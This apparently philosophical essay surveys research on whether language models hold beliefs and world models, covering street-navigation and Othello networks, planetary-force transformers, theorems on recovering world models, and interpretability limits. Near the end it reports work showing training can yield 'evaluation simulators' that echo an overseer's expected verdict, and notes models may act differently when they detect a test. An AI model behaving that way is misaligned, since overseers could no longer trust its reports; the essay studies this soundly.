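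Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that each network's directions implied. They kept every intersection in its real position and used real streets wherever they could, adding a new street only when a network gave an illegal turn. Even the map from the network trained on random routes had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, they took correct directions and added random errors at the network's error rate. The map from those directions was much closer to the real one.

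So the network does not seem to have a good map that it sometimes misreads. It does not seem to have a single false map either, although the method considered only maps with the intersections in their real positions. The walker's beliefs about distances would still fit together even if her map put the abbey in the wrong place.

The flaws matter when a driver has to leave the planned route. Vafa and colleagues randomly replaced some of the networks' chosen turns with other legal turns and let the networks continue. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of legal routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The network trained on random routes did far better: 97% of its routes were still legal when half the turns were replaced, and 74% when three-quarters were. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative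 AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* suggests that random training data may help because it shows a network a wider range of possible next steps.

Othello networks showed the same contrast. Vafa and colleagues tested two that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on artificial games. The championship network usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board, and its play broke down as soon as the researchers substituted other legal moves. The network trained on artificial games usually treated such openings alike and played almost perfectly despite the substitutions.

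### Three people and three seats

Vafa and colleagues also gave their tests to general-purpose language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state of a puzzle is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far leave open. This is a belief state in Stalnaker's sense, and it starts with six possible worlds. "A is in seat 2" leaves two arrangements open, and "B is two seats away from C" leaves the same two. A solver that tracks the open arrangements should accept the same further statements after either one.

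GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21. The highest score in the study's table was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although the accompanying text puts every model below 40%. Most of the time, the models gave different verdicts on what could follow two sets of statements with the same coarse-grained content. People also need a moment to see that the two statements about A, B and C are equivalent, so a model may fail because it hasn't worked out the consequences, rather than because it has no belief state. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not show how current models would do.

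### Kepler or Newton?

A network can also pass every test on one task and fail when it has to apply the same knowledge to another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions. Newton explained the orbits by a force between two bodies that is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. The same law applied to many other problems.

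Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of later positions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict forces, using only a few correct examples. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the rule a network learns from them reveals its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule it tends to learn. A network that already represented the world in Newton's terms should have learned the forces easily.

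It did not. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues next trained it on forces from 10,000 simulated solar systems and searched for formulas that summarised its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison system that received the true masses and positions, the search found Newton's law every time.

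Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and neighbouring bins began training with unrelated vectors. Even after training, the best weighted sum of a vector's numbers matched the true coordinate only roughly (R² of 0.86). Calculating a force that depends on distance requires knowing how far apart the objects are. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

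Their results then depended on how many past positions a network could use. With 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian one made smaller errors when predicting far ahead.

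For one planet going around a fixed sun, the two approaches describe the same orbits, so an observer who sees only predicted positions has little evidence for choosing between them. If a second star passed by, their predictions would differ, because the planet would leave its ellipse but the force law would still hold. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a Newtonian network could handle situations very unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Their simulations were also simpler than the earlier ones, because the sun's pull depended on distance alone and the networks did not have to work out any masses.

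The networks in these studies of streets, Othello and orbits were all small by current standards, and the researchers trained each one from scratch on a single kind of data. The networks' failures show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a coherent world model, but we cannot infer from them what a language model trained on thousands of physics textbooks would do.

### Recovering a model from choices

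In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that one class of agents needs an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need one, because an agent can keep consulting the world itself. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that some people would find a world model implicit in any rule for choosing actions. Richens and colleagues define it more strictly, as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state, with a limit on how wrong the estimate can be.

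Their theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

1. It has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
2. The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time.
3. The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal may be simple, such as reaching a certain state eventually or on the next time step. It may also be a sequence of simple goals, or offer a choice between alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest alternative.

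The agent can do somewhat worse than the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, and the permitted failure rate δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It must meet this standard for all goals up to some depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent has consistent preferences or plans ahead.

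They then show that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.37 if the agent can handle goals of depth 5, 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Greater depth can make up for a lack of skill, so at depth 501 the error is at most 0.1 even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9). The bound is less useful for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 can be about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent can be competent without having learned much about unlikely transitions.

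An observer can extract the model by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose a lever releases a coin with probability 0.3. The observer tells the agent either to turn left and then get at most k coins from 100 pulls, or to turn right and then get more than k. If k is 10, a good agent turns right, because it will probably get more than 10 coins. If k is 50, it turns left. As the observer raises k, the best choice switches from right to left at 30, so the observer can infer a probability of about 30/100. The umbrella problem does not arise, because the observer sets the goals and so cannot explain the choice by rescaling unknown desires.

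The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the next step, its choices put no limits on any transition probability. Roughly, this is because such a choice shows which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is to work. An agent would choose the same lever whether the two levers' chances of working were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01.

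They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. But the average error in the recovered model was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

### What the theorem shows about belief

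The theorem shows that someone with the agent's choices could calculate the transition probabilities, but not that the agent calculates or uses them, so in this respect it proves less than the paper's title suggests. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would count as containing a world model, although interpretability researchers would not say it has one. Richens and colleagues accept that their result does not show how an agent uses the model or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. This limitation may not matter much to a dispositionalist, since the table would have the same dispositions as an agent that planned.

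Another difficulty is that the theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities, whereas beliefs can be false. An agent that succeeds at long tasks cannot be badly wrong about the transitions those tasks depend on, which is why its choices carry so much information about the world. To recover an agent's own picture of the world instead, Richens and colleagues change one assumption, so that the agent must come close to the best possible success according to *its own* model, whether or not that model is accurate. The same method then recovers that model. This version is closer to Lewis's project, but it has to assume that the agent has a model and mostly acts on it, which is in doubt for the network giving directions in Manhattan.

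Richens and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds when an agent sees only part of its environment, as a language model usually does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the theorem to that case.

### Two models of the same patients

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) sounds like a rebuttal of the theorem, which Richens and Everitt also worked on. The agent in this paper is grounded, meaning that it knows exactly how each of its decisions affects everything measured in its present environment. It always chooses the decision that its model predicts will have the best average outcome, and the observer sees all the outcomes. Even so, the observer cannot always predict the agent's choice after the environment changes.

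In their example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Success depends partly on a patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, and partly on unrecorded features. The system might have either of two causal models. Both contain the same five equally common types of patient, and the table shows which treatments would work for each type.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | As things are (both models) | Pressure fixed at 1, first model | Pressure fixed at 1, second model |
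|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | only 1 works | only 1 works | only 1 works |
| 2 | 0 | only 1 works | neither works | only 0 works |
| 3 | 0 | only 0 works | only 1 works | only 0 works |
| 4 | 1 | both work | both work | both work |
| 5 | 0 | neither works | only 1 works | only 0 works |
| **Success rate of treatment 1** | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Success rate of treatment 0** | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

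As things are, the two models match on everything anyone can observe, including how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. A system with either model will prefer treatment 1. If the patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1, a system with the first model will still choose treatment 1, but a system with the second will switch to treatment 0. No amount of behaviour from before this change can show which model a system has.

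The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They disagree about the other three types, because no one has seen what happens to those patients when their blood pressure is 1.

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem states exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. When she has no further information about the individual patient, she can calculate a range for each treatment:

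- lowest possible success rate = share of patients with pressure 1 and a successful outcome
- highest possible success rate = that share + share of patients with pressure 0

A treatment's success rate is at its lowest possible value if the treatment would fail for everyone whose blood pressure had to change, and at its highest if it would work for all of them. The observer can rule out a treatment only if its highest possible rate is below the lowest possible rate of another. Here treatment 1 could succeed for 40% to 100% of the patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so she cannot rule out either.

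She could do so if the data covered more of the new situation. Suppose 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and these patients contributed 0.7 to the overall success rate with treatment 1 and 0.2 with treatment 0. The overall success rate would then be between 0.7 and 0.8 with treatment 1 and between 0.2 and 0.3 with treatment 0, so the system would never choose treatment 0, whichever model it had. The theorem is an "if and only if", so whenever the ranges overlap, there are two models that fit all the observed behaviour and lead to opposite choices.

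Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges. But if the agent learns that part of the environment has changed without learning how, the observer can rule out nothing. The observer also cannot infer from behaviour whether the agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to another group, because no one can see that alternative outcome.

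Uncertainty about what the agent wants makes prediction harder still. Suppose the medical system has learned to pursue some sign of health that is related to the recorded outcome but not identical to it. If the observer knows that the two are closely related, she can still infer some limits on the system's preferences, though looser ones, but she can infer none if she knows nothing about how they are related.

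### What the observer can vary

The two papers are compatible because their observers differ in what they can change. In the first, the observer can give the agent any goal, but the environment stays the same, and she learns how that environment behaves. In the second, she already has equivalent knowledge, because grounding means that the agent knows the effect of each of its decisions. She wants to predict what the agent would do in a different environment, so she needs to know its beliefs about causes that its own decisions have never affected.

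Richens and colleagues point out that if two features of an environment always change together, an agent can pursue any goal there without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone directly changes one of them. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, so adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

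This suggests a way to settle the medical case. If giving the second drug were one of the system's actions, the drug's effects would be among the transition probabilities. An observer could then set goals involving the drug and recover the system's estimates of those effects, provided the system was good enough at pursuing the goals. If a belief about the drug isn't relevant to any available goal, it doesn't affect what the system does now, though it would guide the system if the drug appeared.

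Researchers who study language models are in a better position than Bellot and colleagues' observer, since a prompt can describe a new environment as easily as a new goal. For example, they can tell the model that the patients take a second drug. But they have to assume that the model responds to the description as it would to the real situation.

### States with the same future

Even an observer who could give a system every possible series of inputs, and record what it did each time, could not answer some questions about its world model. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study this limit for engineers who build artificial environments for testing agents. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer gives a brain sensations so convincing that the brain cannot tell it is in a vat. An agent likewise meets its environment only through its own actions and their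 outcomes, so no agent can distinguish two environments that always return the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, for the same actions.

Rosas and colleagues call the relation between actions and outcomes an interface, and define a world model as any set of hidden states that could generate it. An interface always has more than one world model. At one extreme, a model could use the entire history of actions and outcomes as its state, which works but discards no information. A model with fewer states merges any two that would respond in the same way to all future actions.

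Their argument concerns an environment as an agent encounters it, but it applies equally to an observer who sees only an agent's inputs and outputs. Take two machines, each with a button and a lamp, where every press switches the lamp on or off. The first has two internal states, "on" and "off". The second repeatedly counts presses from 0 to 3, and its lamp is on whenever the count is odd. Nobody could tell the machines apart, however many times they pressed the button. An observer of the second machine can work out that it distinguishes odd counts from even ones, but not that it also distinguishes 0 from 2.

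Even at best, behaviour can't distinguish two internal states if no sequence of inputs could ever make them behave differently. A world model worked out from behaviour therefore has to merge them into one state, which is a form of coarse-graining. Shai and colleagues relied on the same kind of merging when they compared a network's activations with the smallest model of its training data.

A pattern of inputs and outputs does not determine what a system's beliefs are about. A set of possible worlds is about something, such as Lisbon or the trains, so the content worked out from behaviour is not quite the coarse-grained content of the possible-worlds view. Directions that fit Manhattan perfectly would also fit a perfect simulation of Manhattan, or a city on another planet with the same layout. An interpreter needs other facts, such as where the system's training data came from, to say which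 city the system has beliefs about.

The Myhill–Nerode tests measure how close a network comes to merging the right states. The Manhattan networks merged too little, often treating two routes to the same corner as leading to different places. In their later study, Vafa and colleagues found Othello networks that merged too much. Networks trained to write out the whole board produced some boards that were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to choose a legal move, but two boards that allow the same next moves may allow different ones a turn later. A test that checked only one move at a time would not detect that a network had grouped such boards together.

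Even the smallest model that fits all of a system's behaviour may not resemble the system's internals. Rosas and colleagues show that using quasi-probabilities, which obey looser rules than ordinary probabilities, can make models even more compact, but that the resulting states are harder to interpret. The system may also have more internal states than its behaviour requires, like the machine that counts to four to switch a lamp on and off.

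## Can internal evidence settle what behaviour leaves open?

An engineer who opened the two lamp machines would see that one of them counts to four, which she could not have learned from any sequence of button presses. Lewis let his interpreter use every physical fact about Karl, including facts about his brain, and researchers who can read every number inside a language model have a similar advantage. But the numbers are not labelled with what they represent, so researchers need further argument to infer a belief from them.

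### One picture, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a good example of different internals behind the same behaviour in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's response to every pixel, whereas a language model has too many possible prompts for anyone to list all its responses. Each unit inside the network also produces a value for every pixel, so researchers can display those values as pictures too and follow how the network builds the final image.

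Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks through an open-ended search instead of training them towards a fixed target, produced a network that drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network as an ordinary layered network without changing its computation, then trained another network conventionally to produce the same skull.

The two networks had very different internal representations. The evolved network had close to one mechanism for each feature of the image, and it kept independent features separate. The trained network's representation was "fractured", meaning that several disconnected mechanisms did the same job, and "entangled", meaning that features that should have been independent affected one another. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a program with slightly different copies of the same code pasted into many files.

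Suppose one network computes a pixel's distance from the middle of a face and uses it to draw both eyes, while another draws each eye with separate machinery, and the two faces match pixel for pixel. Changing the weight that controls eye size enlarges both eyes in the first network but only one in the second. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights of their networks, the less fractured ones were much better at producing meaningful variations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent for every ordinary observation and still respond differently to interventions.

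Kumar and colleagues offer the picture networks as an analogy for language models. Their claim that large models are fractured is still a hypothesis. They expect the fracturing to be worst where training data are sparse. A fractured model might have separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, so it could learn a better method in one subject without improving in the other.

### From machinery to content

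Two systems can have different internal mechanisms and still represent the same thing. The two face-drawing networks might both represent two eyes of the same size, even though one stores the size once and the other stores it twice. To infer what a system represents from its internal mechanisms, researchers need a theory of content.

Many theories combine the two principles that Chalmers describes, information and use. On these theories, a state represents the size of the eyes if it varies with their size and the network relies on it to draw them. Information alone is not enough, because it is too easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour and their colours happen to match some pattern in the world. The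 colours would not represent the pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Jacqueline Harding's account of representation in language models therefore includes an intervention to test whether the model uses the information.

On a theory of this kind, two models can differ in belief even when their current answers are the same. Two models might both give six o'clock as a museum's closing time and plan visits to end by then. One relies on a single stored time for both tasks, while the other uses one state to answer questions and another to plan. The first has one belief about closing time, while the second is better described as fragmented. If each model then learns that the museum now closes at five, the second might correct its answers but still plan visits that end at six. Internal evidence could reveal this risk before anyone had seen the mistake, so it would interest even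 an interpretationist, who cares about everything a system would do.

### Several algorithms in one network

Theories of content also need a correct description of the mechanism, and there may be several equally good ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

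Researchers usually look for the mechanism behind a behaviour in one of two ways. They can find a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right outputs by itself, and then interpret its units. Or they can propose an algorithm and search the network for its steps. To test a proposed step, they take the activations that supposedly hold its result from a run on one input, insert them into a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the algorithm.

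Neither approach narrowed the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that computed "exclusive or" without error, and individual circuits whose units had several possible interpretations. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and each passed every swap test in more than one place in the network.

The museum and train example shows why this matters for belief. Suppose a network receives both facts as inputs and has to say whether exactly one holds. It might check whether at least one holds and whether they don't both hold, then join the results with "and". Or it might check for "museum only" and "trains only", then join those results with "or".

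| Museum open, trains running | At least one | Not both | Museum only | Trains only | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 0, 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | yes | no | no | no | no |

Chalmers's thought log would have different entries for the two algorithms, although they always give the same answer. If both pass the tests, researchers don't know which entries to write. Finding more than one algorithm that passes may sometimes be harmless, since a network can contain spare circuits or even run two algorithms side by side. But researchers would need evidence of this beyond the usual tests.

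The problem gets worse if researchers may use any map from activations to an algorithm's steps. A layer that has only copied the two inputs holds a different pair of numbers for each of the four cases, so a researcher can assign any values to each pair. She can read (1, 0) as "at least one: yes, not both: yes" or as "museum only: yes, trains only: no". Either reading can pass the swap tests. To change "not both" to "no", she replaces (1, 0) with (1, 1), and the network's answer changes to "no", as the algorithm predicts. If a test requires a combination that no input produces, such as "no" for both "at least one" and "not both", she can assign it to a spare pattern like (0.01, 0) that leads to the right output. She can even claim that the layer already contains the final answer, although her map is what calculates it from the copied inputs. Given enough freedom, she could find almost any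 algorithm with the right outputs in any layer that keeps different inputs apart.

An obvious remedy is to limit the map, for example to a weighted sum with a cut-off. This rules out her claim that the copying layer contains the final answer. Whatever the weights, the sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same total as those for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two can't both be above a cut-off that the other two are below. But the limit does not help her choose between the algorithms, because weighted sums can read off all four intermediate steps. The inputs add up to more than 0.5 when at least one fact holds and less than 1.5 when at most one does, and subtracting one input from the other identifies "museum only" and "trains only".

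The best justification for this limit is that the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can immediately use any fact that can be read with a weighted sum. If reading a fact takes more calculation, the network has probably not worked it out yet. The limit still rests partly on an assumption about how networks store information, and that assumption can fail even for a network that does its task perfectly, as it did for the hand-built transformer that tracked a hidden process without representing its beliefs linearly.

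Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a learned world model also helps. All four intermediate steps fail it in the copying layer, because they could be computed just as easily as weighted sums of the inputs. Finding them there is therefore not evidence that the network has carried out either algorithm. In a later layer, both pairs of steps might pass.

Méloux and colleagues discuss no longer requiring a unique explanation and instead accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. This may be enough for an engineer, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what the network treated as true while reaching its answer. They also consider stricter criteria and a framework that checks an explanation in several complementary ways. Their networks were tiny, and it is unclear how the problem scales with size. A large model has more behaviour that an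 explanation must fit, but it also has far more places where an algorithm might seem to be.

### What is the structure about?

Even a uniquely correct description of a network's structure would not show what the structure is about. Williams examines theories based on structural correspondence, which matches internal states to outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In rats, for example, neurons called place cells respond to particular locations, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Abdou and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where prompts about similar colours produced somewhat similar activations.

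Such matches are easy to find. Williams imagines that distances in a frog's brain activity happen to match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. For a language model, a more serious alternative is that the activations represent the statistics of language. People use words for similar colours in similar ways, so activations that match the colours will also match the usage of colour words. The same alternative applied to the map of American places. Examining the activations more closely will not settle which match matters, because the activations are the same on either reading.

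Williams therefore asks whether the model exploits the correspondence. It does so only if later processing responds to the internal relations and the model's success depends on how well those relations match the outside ones. He finds some evidence of the first condition in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. To answer a question about Poland's capital, a model added a certain vector to its activations, which turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it produced "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding the vector is at most part of the mechanism.

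The condition about success is harder to apply, because it depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard and people still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the next word. The reading about cities fits the first task, and the statistics reading fits the second.

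Williams uses a system's history to choose between tasks. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit survived because such things were usually food, so catching food counts as success. The equivalent history for a language model is its training, and human ratings may give a model a different task from predicting text, much as Hofweber and colleagues argued about truth. Williams concludes that models trained only on text might represent the world beyond text, and that whether they do is an empirical question. If he is right about history, researchers cannot answer that question from a model's present behaviour and activations without records of its training.

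### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede raise a similar objection to truth probes. A probe trained on true and false statements might detect whether a claim is reasonable, or whether experts believe it, instead of whether it is true. Researchers can test for some of these alternatives by using statements where they differ from truth, such as popular misconceptions. Expert belief is harder to separate from truth because researchers usually label statements by consulting experts. They cannot easily collect truths that every expert rejects, although they could invent a small world and decide its facts themselves.

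Friedman and Duede worry mainly that an acceptance could be mistaken for a belief. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting something means treating it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A builder may believe that an old beam would hold but plan the work as if it would break. Acceptances can be largely accurate, fit together, cover many subjects and guide action, so a state could do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers tell the two apart by varying the circumstances, because acceptances change with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts.

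This test needs care because the stakes also affect what a believer does. Someone who is 90% sure that a beam will hold may walk under it but refuse to build a nursery there, with no change in her confidence. To distinguish belief from acceptance, researchers have to check whether a single credence explains her choices at all the stakes, as in the test with bridges and detours.

Friedman and Duede conclude that interpretability research needs evidence of how a model behaves across varied settings. They borrow the argument from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They treat the conversation as a language model's setting. Researchers can vary the training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. Friedman and Duede also call for severe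 tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail.

Friedman and Duede give the example of a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for opinions and then gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. Both the models' stated opinions and their choices shifted after they debated the issue or read about it. Friedman and Duede point out that this result is useful even if models have no beliefs.

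The best reply is that researchers can use probes in varied settings too. They could read the model's activations for "the beam will hold" while making the consequences of a collapse more serious, and again after adding an inspector's report. If the reading changed with the report but not with the consequences, it would look more like belief than acceptance. Friedman and Duede are right that most probing studies don't do this, and they note that designing a suitable dataset would be a research task in itself. But this criticism applies to the experiments done so far, not to the use of internal evidence in general.

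Behavioural evidence also has gaps that testing in more settings may not fill. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model might act differently when it detects a test. In the medical example, nothing the system did before the second drug arrived could show which causal model it had. Friedman and Duede allow that interpretability may produce important results, but doubt that these will be the largest part of the account.

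### Starting from the whole system

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) give behaviour a larger role. They begin with what they regard as plain observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They then add the premises that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about the topic, that anything that knows things has beliefs, and that anything that answers questions performs actions and so has intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent.

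They do not claim that these connections hold by definition. They think that an action is strong evidence of an intention, and that only strong contrary evidence could override it. They also hold that finding a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state.

Cappelen and Dever's argument against necessity uses an imaginary speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. She rarely uses it when speaking and mostly adapts remembered sentences by rough shortcuts, which the module occasionally checks and corrects. Cappelen and Dever say that she is still following the rules, but a scientist who examined her brain while she spoke would find only the shortcuts. The scientist could reply that a longer examination would have found the module. They answer that the module could be outside her head, for instance in a linguist who corrects her. This resembles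 Williams's appeal to training history, since in both cases the content depends partly on how the system was corrected.

Cappelen and Dever argue that internal evidence alone is not sufficient to establish content. They consider a unit in an image network that responds most strongly to a picture that looks to researchers like a dog's snout. The picture is only an arrangement of pixels, and researchers supplied the label, so something else has to make the unit's activity about snouts. Cappelen and Dever allow that something might, and that probing combined with philosophical argument could establish this. A theory that combines information and use is an attempt to explain what makes the activity about snouts, so their objection is to inferring content directly from a mechanism.

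A critic can object that "understands the question" assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Cappelen and Dever spend several chapters answering this objection. Even if they succeed, their argument does little to show which picture of the world a model has. Someone who grants that a model has beliefs about the museum and the trains may still not know whether it thinks the two are related.

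### Training a model to say what it believes

If researchers could rely on a model to report its beliefs, they could ask it about the museum and the trains. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem of training a model to do this "eliciting latent knowledge". The knowledge is called latent because it concerns things the developers cannot observe themselves. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that some kinds of training cannot guarantee success.

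One formal account represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's model. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report may be honest without being truthful. Its proof assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that questions refer to those variables unambiguously, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions remove many of the difficulties about content, so the agent has a definite belief to report.

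In one of their examples, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to give the labels. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct. It might instead learn to predict what the engineer would say, which makes it an evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases:

1. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, then, under some further technical conditions, every model that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. Honest answers would lose points whenever the engineer was predictably wrong.
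2. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds if the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce any of them.

The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty but gives no estimate of how likely a simulator is, and it depends heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between agents that get the training answers right. If training could produce any such agent, and a simulator is one, then training could produce a simulator. Real training methods may favour some of these agents over others, for example because one rule is simpler to learn, although nobody has shown that they favour honest ones.

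The impossibility claim covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work. Such feedback could help if it distinguished honest agents from simulators, because training would then no longer reward both equally. But a probe trained on code that the engineer labelled correctly is as ambiguous as the model, because it may detect either correctness or the engineer's verdict. Researchers could add flawed programs that the engineer would approve, but only if they already knew about the flaws.

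### A case that needs both kinds of evidence

Suppose a model is reviewing a program and can ask for a second check before release. The check would delay the release, and a missed flaw would take 90 hours to repair. Researchers vary the length of the delay and find that the model asks for the check whenever the delay would be less than nine hours.

If the model gives an hour of delay the same weight as an hour of repairs, its choices imply a credence of 9/90, or 0.1, that the program is flawed. But it may have learned that users hate waiting. If it gives an hour of delay five times as much weight, the same choices imply a credence of 0.5.

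| | Credence in a flaw | Cost of an hour's delay, in hours of repair | Expected repairs avoided | Cost of a nine-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unworried model | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 90 = 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Worried model | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 9 × 5 = 45 |

The choices alone can't exclude a credence of 0.5. Suppose researchers study the model's scheduling decisions on tasks unrelated to code and find a direction in its activations that encodes how much weight the model gives to lost time. Shifting the activations along that direction changes its choices as predicted, and the reading is the same for an hour of delay as for an hour of repairs. This evidence doesn't exclude a credence of 0.5 either, because it contains nothing about the program. A model that weighs delay and repairs equally and has a credence of 0.5 would accept a delay of up to 45 hours.

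Together, the choices and the activations rule out the higher credence of 0.5. The choices fit that credence only if the model treats delay as five times as bad as repairs, and the activations show that it treats them as equally bad. Someone could still defend the higher credence by claiming that the model weighs time differently when it reviews code. Researchers can check this by repeating the activation measurement during the review.

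They would also have to make sure the model was acting on its own estimate. If it was choosing as it expected the engineer to choose, 0.1 would be its prediction of the engineer's credence. To test this, they could plant a flaw that the model can find but that they know the engineer would miss. A model acting on its own estimate should then accept a longer delay, while one imitating the engineer should still stop at nine hours.
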